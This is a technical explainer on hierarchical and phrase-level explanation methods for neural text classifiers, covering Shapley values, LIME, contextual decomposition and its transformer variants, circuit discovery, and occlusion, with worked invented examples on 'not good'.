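# Explaining how words and phrases interact in neural text classifiers

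## What word-by-word explanations leave out

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It predicts the label with the highest probability. For about a decade the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a series of processing stages called layers. Nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly off those numbers, so researchers have built separate methods for explaining predictions. The usual explanation gives every word an importance score, which measures how far the word pushes the classifier towards a given label, and shows the scores as colours over the text.

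Word scores work badly when words change one another's effect. In "not a bad film", "bad" looks negative by itself but helps make the phrase mildly favourable. Hierarchical explanations try to deal with this by scoring spans, which are runs of consecutive words from a single word up to the whole text, and showing how short spans combine into longer ones. Most of the founding work dates from 2018 to 2023, and much of it concerns classifiers that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

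### The classifiers and the film reviews

Three kinds of network recur in that work. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Its gates control how much of the old summary remains after each new word. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, and each filter responds to certain patterns in a window of a few neighbouring words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a stack of transformer layers. Each layer uses self-attention to recompute every word's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the words in the text. BERT's developers trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, and users then train it further on labelled examples of their own task.

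In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) used three classifiers in a set-up typical of the period: a one-layer LSTM, a CNN with filters three to five words wide, and a twelve-layer BERT. Their accuracies on single sentences from film reviews were 84.2%, 85.0% and 92.4%, respectively. All three can, in principle, treat "not good" as something other than "not" plus "good". A simpler classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word cannot, so its list of weights is a complete explanation.

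Today's large language models are also transformers, but they are far larger and mainly generate text. Researchers have recently adapted word-scoring methods to these models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) cites several examples.

The review sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They used a parser to divide each of 11,855 sentences from film reviews into a tree of nested phrases. They then paid crowd workers to judge the sentiment of all 215,154 phrases in the trees, with three judges for each phrase. The judges saw the phrases in random order, so that the rest of the sentence could not influence their answers, and rated each one on a slider with 25 positions. Most answers fell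 on a handful of positions, and the researchers merged the scale into five classes from very negative to very positive.

The treebank therefore records where sentiment changes within a sentence, as well as the sentiment of the whole sentence. In the tree for "not very good", the phrase "very good" is positive and the whole is negative. Negation can also weaken sentiment without reversing it. As Socher and colleagues point out, a film that is "not terrible" is less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily good. All these labels are human judgements about phrases, and they don't show how any particular classifier handles those phrases.

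Many experiments use a two-class version, SST-2, which drops the neutral sentences and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a check on whether SST-2's vocabulary is so simple that methods sensitive to interactions cannot outperform simpler ones. This worry is reasonable, because if a single word like "awful" reveals the sentiment of most reviews, handling phrases well gives a method little advantage.

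### Scoring one word at a time

Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value are the standard ways to score words without looking inside the network. All three rely on masking, which means deleting words from the input or replacing them with a padding token (a meaningless filler symbol).

Leave-one-out is the simplest. It masks one word, runs the classifier again and takes the difference:

$$\text{score}(i) = f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

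Here $f$ is the classifier's output for the label under study, $x$ is the full text and $x \setminus i$ is the text without word $i$. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to networks trained on SST, using the log-likelihood of the correct label as the output. Some words got negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. Two of the most extreme were "revelatory", in a negative review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance", and "bonehead", in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The patterns Li and colleagues found in these cases included sentiment words whose context reversed their sentiment, words in the scope of "should" ("i should be enjoying this"), and words inside a concession. In each case the problem comes from how the word interacts with its context, which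 a score for the word alone can't show.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which masks many words at once. LIME represents the text as a row of digits, one per word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It then masks words at random to make thousands of damaged copies, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The linear model may use only a few words, and its coefficients are those words' importance scores.

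Word-by-word explanations can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. But they warned that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

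The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the inputs to a model and the winnings are its output. For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

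where $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Start with every word masked, reveal the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves when word $i$ appears. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average.

The Shapley values of all the words, added to the output for the fully masked text, give exactly the output for the full text. Leave-one-out scores lack this property. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that work by adding up scores, only Shapley values combine it with two further conditions. An absent input must get no score, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because a sentence of twenty words has over a million subsets, so in practice software estimates them from a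 sample of subsets.

These scores all depend on what replaces a masked word. Padding tokens and randomly drawn substitute words can produce different values of $v(S)$, and so different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no scoring method is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

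### "Not good" in invented numbers

Even if everyone agreed on how to mask words, a problem would remain, as the two-word text "not good" shows. The table gives the probability of "negative" from two classifiers for this text. The classifiers and numbers are invented.

| Visible words | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| "good" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
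| "not good" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Classifier A behaves much as an English speaker would expect. "Good" by itself is strongly positive, "not" by itself is close to neutral, and together they are strongly negative. For its Shapley values there are only two orders to average. If "not" comes first it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and if it comes second, from 0.1 to 0.9:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.8) = +0.45$$

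"Good" moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 if it comes first, and from 0.6 to 0.9 if it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.4 + 0.3) = -0.05$$

The two scores correctly add up to 0.40, the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The word "good" pushes the prediction strongly towards "positive" when it stands alone, and nearly as strongly towards "negative" after "not". Its score averages these two effects to nearly zero, which hides the reversal and makes "good" look almost irrelevant.

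Leave-one-out does no better. It gives "not" a score of +0.8 and "good" a score of +0.3, which sum to 1.1, although the probability rose by only 0.4. It also makes "good" look like a negative word and doesn't show that "good" is positive on its own.

Both sets of scores omit the interaction, which is a group's joint effect on the prediction minus the sum of its members' separate effects. For classifier A, the separate effects are +0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "good", which sum to −0.3. The joint effect is +0.4, so the interaction is 0.7, larger in magnitude than the joint effect or either separate effect. A model with such interactions is non-additive.

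Classifier B has no interaction. "Not" adds 0.45 and "good" subtracts 0.05 whatever else is visible, so their Shapley values are +0.45 and −0.05, exactly as in classifier A, even though the two classifiers would disagree badly about a review that consisted only of the word "good". No other way of averaging would fix this. Two words produce four probabilities, one for each subset of the words, but a starting value and two scores make only three numbers, so some information is lost. The shortage gets much worse with more words, because each added word doubles the number of subsets but adds only one score.

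A LIME-style linear fit has the same limit. If all four versions of the text are weighted equally, the best-fitting linear model for classifier A again has coefficients of +0.45 and −0.05, and it misses each of the four probabilities by 0.175. LIME can at least report that error to the user as a warning, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest.

The same problem occurs with real classifiers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "a waste of good performance", which a classifier labels negative. LIME correctly picks out "waste" but doesn't explain why "good" did not count in the film's favour. Sun describes a similar case in fact-checking, where a name occurs in both a claim and the evidence for it. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, and a score for either one alone cannot express that match.

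Word-by-word explanations leave out more when words interact more strongly. They lose very little when one strong word determines the classifier's output, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that linear explanations worked quite well for several of the models they tried. The losses should be greatest for text with negation, contrast or irony.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation of "not good" that groups the two words and colours the pair as negative will satisfy most readers because it matches how they understand the phrase, but it may not match how the classifier processes it. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with human judgement, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

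Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were dangerously confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because nonsense highlights would warn them of errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human opinion of an explanation is not evidence of its faithfulness, which needs tests on the model itself. They expect no method to pass such tests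 perfectly, since an explanation simplifies the model and loses something, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Coloured word maps assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Classifier A violates this assumption. Its Shapley values are correct averages, but a reader who concludes from the −0.05 that "good" hardly matters to the classifier is wrong. Hierarchical explanations carry a different risk. A diagram in which "not" joins "good" and turns it negative matches how people read the phrase, so it would look just as convincing if the classifier's output actually depended on the director's name.

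### From words to groups

Chen and colleagues use "layer" both for BERT's twelve transformer layers and, in an appendix, for the top and bottom rows of an explanation diagram. The two uses are unrelated, so to avoid confusion, it helps to keep "layer" for a processing stage of the network and to call a row of the diagram a "level". Higher levels of the diagram show longer spans of text, but a later layer of the network may still hold a separate vector for every word. If a method splits a five-word text one cut at a time until only single words remain, the diagram has five levels, whether the network has one layer or twelve.

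Most hierarchical methods score groups of words, measure the interactions between them, and arrange the groups into levels. HEDGE, the method of Chen and colleagues, does each step separately. One function scores any span, another measures how strongly two neighbouring spans interact, and a search procedure starts from the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the interaction is weakest. Other methods use one number for two of the steps, or take the arrangement from a parser. Each step can also fail on its own. For example, a method may score "not good" accurately but never display the score, because the arranging step has already grouped "not" with the words before it.

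## Scoring a phrase by splitting the network's activations

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a phrase using the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the words to the prediction. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. CD runs the network on the full, unmasked text and splits every activation into a part that comes from the chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The phrase's part of the final output is its importance score.

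In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed contextual decomposition (CD) for LSTMs. One of their examples is the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. Four earlier methods rated "favorite" in this phrase as neutral or negative. CD rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is much closer to how a reader would understand the phrase.

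### How CD splits an LSTM

After each word $t$, an LSTM updates two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ is its running summary of the text, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the version of the summary that it passes to the next step:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
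h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

$x_t$ is the word's vector, the $W$s and $V$s are weight matrices, the $b$s are constants called biases, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The vector $g_t$ holds proposed new content. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of that content enters the summary, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old summary is kept. The output gate $o_t$, which has the same form as the other gates, controls how much of the summary passes into the hidden state. After the last word, a final matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into one raw score per label, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

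CD writes both vectors as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ terms hold the contributions from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ terms hold those that involve at least one word outside it. All of them start at zero, and at each word CD computes the new $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the old ones. Matrix multiplication is easy to split, because $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The squashing functions and the products are harder, because their outputs don't separate directly into a $\beta$ part and a $\gamma$ part.

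For the squashing functions, CD averages over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, but with the inputs of one function in place of the words of a text. With two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl([\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\bigr)$$

If $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 1$, the output is $\tanh(3)$, or about 0.995, of which $y_1$ gets about 0.599 and $y_2$ about 0.396. A gate has at most four inputs (the current word, the old $\beta$, the old $\gamma$ and the bias), so there are few orders to average over. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first.

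Each gate is now a sum of three pieces, which can be written $i_t = i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b$ for the phrase, the other words and the bias. The proposed content $g_t$ splits in the same way. If the current word belongs to the phrase, its share goes into the $\beta$ piece, and otherwise into the $\gamma$ piece. Multiplying out $i_t \odot g_t$ gives nine products, and CD assigns three of them to the phrase:

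$$\beta^u_t = i^\beta \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other six go to $\gamma$. Five of them involve a word outside the phrase, and the sixth, bias times bias, involves no word. The forget gate works similarly. The term $(f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ goes to $\beta$, and the rest of $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ goes to $\gamma$.

In a made-up example for one entry of the vectors, the input gate is 0.6, with 0.2 from the phrase, −0.1 from the other words and 0.5 from the bias. The proposed content is −0.2, with 0.4 from the phrase, −0.6 from the other words and 0 from the bias. The network adds 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12 to its summary. CD assigns 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.28 of this to the phrase and the remaining −0.40 to everything else. The other words have reversed the sign of this entry, but CD still counts the phrase's own contribution as positive.

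Adding the phrase's two parts gives the new $\beta^c_t$. CD then splits the outer $\tanh$ by averaging and multiplies each share by the whole output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

Murdoch and colleagues could have split the output gate too, but found that this did not improve their results. The process continues after the phrase has ended, since later words still change the summary. If a later word closes the forget gate, the resulting loss goes to $\gamma$. At the end of the text the prediction is

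$$p = \text{softmax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$$

and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score, with one number for each label. It adds to the logits in the same way as a coefficient in logistic regression, a standard classifier that sums weighted inputs.

CD scores a phrase as a unit, so the score of "not good" need not equal the sum of the scores of "not" and "good". The products that combine "not" with "good" go to $\beta$ when the span is "not good", but to $\gamma$ when the span is only "good". Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score therefore gives a measure of interaction, which Murdoch and colleagues used to study negation.

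$\beta$ depends partly on words outside the phrase, so describing it as coming from the phrase "alone" is slightly inaccurate. The output gate depends on every word so far, and the averaging step uses $\gamma$ to compute $\beta$'s share. Because the same phrase can therefore get different scores in different sentences, *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposes a variant called SCD that averages over sampled contexts.

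### Rules for other kinds of layer

The equations above are specific to LSTMs. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) restates CD as one rule for each kind of layer, so that it can run on CNNs and other networks. Each rule takes the previous layer's pair $(\beta, \gamma)$ and returns a new pair $(\beta', \gamma')$ that adds up to the layer's true output. The full method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), combines the CD scores with a clustering step that builds a hierarchy.

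A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. A convolutional layer does the same within each window of the input, so one rule covers both:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b$$

The phrase and the rest share the bias in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions. If $W\beta = 3$, $W\gamma = -1$ and $b = 2$, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias and ends up with 4.5, while the rest ends up with −0.5. The two add up to 4, the layer's output.

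A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several activations. In a text CNN, this is usually the activation at the position in the sentence where a filter responded most strongly. CD finds that position in the ordinary run of the network and uses its $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Suppose that at one position the phrase contributes 4 and the other words −3, and that at another the phrase contributes 0 and the other words 2. The totals are 1 and 2, so CD uses the second position, where the phrase contributes 0. CD discards the phrase's contribution of 4 at the first position, just as the network discards that position's activation.

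A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The 2018 rule for it is

$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

The phrase gets what the unit would output if the phrase's part were its only input, and $\gamma'$ takes the remainder.

Before adopting these rules, Singh and colleagues extended the LSTM rules directly, averaging over orders at each ReLU. This worked badly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The heat maps were noisy, and some areas of a picture that should not have mattered got enormous scores. Sharing out the bias reduced the noise, and the new ReLU rule kept the scores to a reasonable size. The two changes made little difference on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits. The case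 for the new rules was therefore mainly that the heat maps looked more sensible, which is evidence of plausibility, and that evidence came from photographs rather than text.

### One unit, several answers

A single ReLU shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose that the phrase contributes $\beta = 2$ to the unit and everything else contributes $\gamma = -3$. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The averaging rule gives the phrase

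$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl([\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(0)] + [\text{ReLU}(-1) - \text{ReLU}(-3)]\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 0) = 1$$

and gives everything else −1. The later rule gives the phrase 2 and everything else −2. Both pairs add up to 0, the true output.

Both splits have the correct sum, but so would 500 and −500, so the sum is no reason to prefer either one. The averaging rule treats the two inputs symmetrically, and for one unit with two inputs it gives exact Shapley values. But averaging at every unit does not give the Shapley value for the whole network. For example, adding a second ReLU directly after the first does not change the function the network computes, because the first ReLU's output is never negative. Yet applying the averaging rule again changes the pair (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), and a third ReLU would halve the phrase's score again. Under the later rule, the pair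 stays at (2, −2).

The later rule has another advantage for studying interactions. Suppose the whole text is "not good", where "good" contributes 2 to the unit and "not" contributes −3. The table gives each span's score under the two rules, and the unit's output when it receives only that span's contribution.

| Span | Averaging rule | Later rule | Output from the span alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
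| "not" | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The bottom row is the score of "not good" minus the scores of its two words. In this unit "not" only blocks "good", so its whole effect is an interaction. The averaging rule divides the effect evenly between the words and gives an interaction of zero, just as Shapley values do for a whole text. The later rule recovers the interaction exactly. The averaging rule is less of a problem in an LSTM, because CD can still pick up interactions from the products between gates. A ReLU network has no such products, so the averaging rule can lose much of the interaction that CD is meant to find.

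These arguments concern a single unit, though, and measurements on whole networks don't consistently favor either set of rules. Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with the human sentiment ratings in SST. The original CD rules reached a correlation of 0.47 on an LSTM and 0.31 on BERT, while the later rules reached 0.19 and 0.37. The low LSTM result may be partly due to applying the later activation rule where it doesn't fit. Jin and colleagues describe it as a rule for activation functions in general, but $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so at an LSTM gate it would credit a phrase with 0.5 even if the phrase contributed nothing. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), a review chapter by two of the developers and a colleague, applies the later rule only to ReLUs and refers readers to the averaging rule for $\sigma$ and $\tanh$.

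Agreement with human ratings tests only whether CD's scores are plausible. The same is true of the word-level check in the original paper, which compared CD's scores for single words with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same reviews. On SST, the correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for integrated gradients (a method based on the network's derivatives), and at most 0.51 for the other three methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for CD and 0.56 for the best method. These figures show that CD's scores are sensible, but not that a phrase's share in some unit should have been 2 instead of 1, because that depends on what the share is supposed to mean.

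### The price of a phrase score

One CD score takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network. Each span needs its own run because the split between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depends on the span. A sentence of twenty words has 210 spans, so scoring all of them is feasible, unlike computing exact Shapley values for its words. Simple masking takes about the same amount of computation as CD, since it removes each span and runs the classifier again.

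CD's main drawback is the engineering work it requires. Masking works on any classifier that returns a probability, but to use CD, someone needs access to the weights and has to choose a rule for every operation in the network. A new architecture usually has at least one operation that the existing rules don't cover.

### Carrying CD over to transformers

For transformers, the main new operation is self-attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its own weighted mixture for word $i$:

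$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The value vector $v_j$ carries information from word $j$, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much of it reaches word $i$. The head computes the weights from two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and uses a softmax to make the weights add up to 1. Every weight therefore depends on many words. Transformers also rescale each vector, in a step called layer normalisation, by a factor that depends on the whole vector.

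Jin and colleagues ran CD on BERT in 2019, along with their own variant, which did not split the softmax or, for short phrases, the scaling factor. Neither version did well. Simply masking a phrase gave scores that correlated better with the human ratings, at 0.41, than those from either version.

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, developed a version called CD-T. It splits the value vectors and leaves the attention weights whole:

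$$\beta^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \gamma^v_j$$

They chose this rule because it was easy to implement and gave reliable results. It has the same weakness as leaving an LSTM's output gate whole. If "not" works by changing how much attention other words give to "good", the rule doesn't attribute that change to "not". For ReLUs, Hsu and colleagues went back to the averaging rule, although Yu, one of the co-authors, had also co-authored the paper that replaced that rule.

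CD-T can also split activations by their place in the network instead of by words, and most later work has used it this way. The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of what the network does on a task. To test an attention head, Hsu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the head's average activation over many texts and $\beta$ to its deviation from that average on the current text. They push both parts forward to the logits and score the head by the average size of $\beta$ there. They add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, then search for the heads that influence those, working backwards until they reach the input.

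The main test used a BERT classifier that assigned grades to prostate cancer from pathology reports. The comparison method, path patching, replaces a head's activation with its average and needs two runs of the network per head, while CD-T needs one. One round of the search took CD-T about 1 hour 52 minutes and path patching 3 hours 37 minutes. With all other heads disabled, CD-T's circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the correct grade, compared with 41.9% for path patching's circuit and just over 1% for randomly chosen heads. CD-T's circuit had 30 heads and path patching's had 18, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Even so, the test provides evidence that the phrase scores above lack, because it intervenes on the network instead of relying on whether the scores look right.

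A revised version of the paper, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, applied CD-T to language models and also passed contributions through the queries and keys. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about an event that lasted "from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a plausible later year. The full model scored 0.817 on this task. Keeping only the attention heads that CD-T selected gave 0.761, and keeping only those that other researchers had identified by hand gave 0.768. The revised version also measured how well CD-T's circuits overlapped with such hand-identified ones. Overlap is limited evidence that a circuit is correct, because a task may have no single correct circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, another discovery method, finds different circuits for the same task depending on the order in which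 it goes through the attention heads.

The revision also introduced another convention for splitting. Over many layers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can grow very large with opposite signs and nearly cancel, which makes the arithmetic unstable. CD-T therefore sets one to zero and the other to their sum when their signs differ. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -3$, one part becomes 0 and the other −1, and after a ReLU both are 0. The phrase's score at this unit can thus be 2, 1 or 0, depending on which CD paper one follows.

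### Successors for large language models

In circuit discovery, the average activation used as $\gamma$ usually comes from matched sentences with, say, the names or years swapped. Ordinary reviews have no obvious matched versions. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) adapted CD-T to sentiment classification of natural text with Llama 3.2 models. They averaged over equal numbers of examples from each class so that the baseline would not favour any label. They also replaced CD-T's unsigned score, which can pick out heads that work against the correct answer, with a signed score that measures how far a head's $\beta$ favours the correct label over the others.

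On Indonesian text, the circuits in the 1-billion-parameter model had about 63 of its 512 heads on average. Keeping only those heads preserved 81% of the model's accuracy, while keeping equally large sets of other heads preserved 39% to 43%. Disabling the circuit lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for random heads outside it. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were less clear. Disabling the circuit lowered accuracy by 54%, but disabling the heads with negative scores, which supposedly worked against the correct label, still lowered it by 31%. The scores clearly identify heads that matter, but a negative score does not reliably show that a head is unhelpful.

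Current models also need rules that BERT did not. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) list CD-T among the six best-tested methods in a software library for circuit discovery. They have tested it on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Many of these models encode word order by rotating the query and key vectors, and many use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of activations. The library handles both with approximations. The gated layers raise the same difficulty that Murdoch and colleagues faced with LSTM gates, because a product of two sums contains cross-terms that the method must allocate between the two parts of the split.

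*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach that avoids most of these choices by freezing more of the network. It first runs the model normally and records the attention weights and the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward layers. It then runs the model again with these values fixed, carrying each hidden state forward in separate parts, one for each input token (a word or piece of a word). For each neuron, it computes how strongly each part drives the neuron, converts these strengths into shares with a softmax, and divides the neuron's output accordingly. The parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, and a single decomposed run covers all the tokens.

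DePass divides only what a neuron outputs, so in the ReLU example it gives both parts 0. A phrase that its context has completely blocked therefore gets no credit at that neuron. The shares are always positive. If $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = -2$, the rest of the text gets a small positive share of the output of 1, even though it lowered that output from 3. This makes DePass poor at detecting negation inside a single neuron, although effects of opposite sign can still appear elsewhere in the network.

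DePass's scores identify tokens that matter to the output. With Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking the top choices of six gradient-based and attention-based methods. Hong and colleagues also gave models false information along with a factual question, then masked the tokens that contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. For Llama 2 7B, the false information reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens that DePass selected raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method called TACS. With Qwen2 7B on a different set of questions, TACS did better, at 68% compared with 65% for DePass.

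## Scoring a phrase by masking it or isolating it

A simpler way to score a phrase is to alter the text and record how the classifier's output changes. Occlusion masks the phrase, while direct feed gives the classifier only the phrase. Both methods need only the classifier's output. The hard part is choosing what surrounds the phrase, because the same phrase can have quite different effects in different contexts.

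### Masking the phrase

Occlusion extends leave-one-out from single words to spans. The score of a phrase $p$ is

$$\text{occlusion}(p) = s(x) - s(x \setminus p)$$

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces the technique to two earlier papers. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it in 2008 to explain individual predictions. Zeiler and Fergus used it in 2014 to check whether an explanation method had found the parts of an input that mattered to a neural network. In text, one can replace the phrase with an unknown-word token instead of deleting it or using padding.

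Occlusion can miss evidence that the text repeats. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", masking one word may barely change the prediction, because the other is enough to make it negative. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Such a set can include both "dull" and "lifeless", but the method doesn't score each phrase.

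### Showing the phrase alone

Direct feed gives the classifier only the phrase and uses the output as the phrase's score. Jin and colleagues used it as a simple baseline that earlier work had neglected. For BERT, they left the sentence in place but switched off attention to everything except the phrase and BERT's classification token.

HEDGE's importance score is a form of direct feed. Chen and colleagues take the span's output for the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and subtract its highest output for any other label:

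$$\psi(p) = f_{\hat{y}}(p) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(p)$$

A positive score means the classifier would give the span alone the same label as the full text. The size of the score measures how far the span is from the decision boundary, where the classifier would switch to another label.

The subtraction matters most when there are more than two labels. Suppose a classifier chooses between negative, neutral and positive, and labels the full text negative. Two spans, each classified by itself, get a probability of 0.40 for "negative". If the first span gets 0.35 for "neutral" and 0.25 for "positive", its score is +0.05. If the second gets 0.02 for "neutral" and 0.58 for "positive", its score is −0.18, because the classifier would label it positive despite giving it the same probability of "negative" as the first.

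### The three scores for "not good"

The invented classifier A labels "not good" negative. The three methods score its spans as follows, with 0.50 as the probability of "negative" when no words are visible:

| Span | Occlusion | Direct feed | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 |
| "good" | 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |
| "not good" | 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 |

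Occlusion scores "good" as negative, while direct feed and HEDGE score it as strongly positive. Both results are correct about the classifier, because occlusion measures the word's effect after "not" and the other two methods measure its effect alone.

The difference causes a problem when someone uses the scores to calculate an interaction. The interaction between "not" and "good" is +0.7, as calculated earlier. Subtracting occlusion's two word scores from its phrase score gives 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7, which has the wrong sign. Each word's occlusion score already contains the whole interaction, because it measures the word's effect with the other word present. Subtracting both scores therefore removes the interaction twice.

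Direct feed gives the right answer once we subtract the starting value of 0.50 from each output. The scores become +0.1, −0.4 and +0.4, so the interaction is 0.4 − (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.7. HEDGE's scores give 1.4 because its scale is twice as wide when there are two labels.

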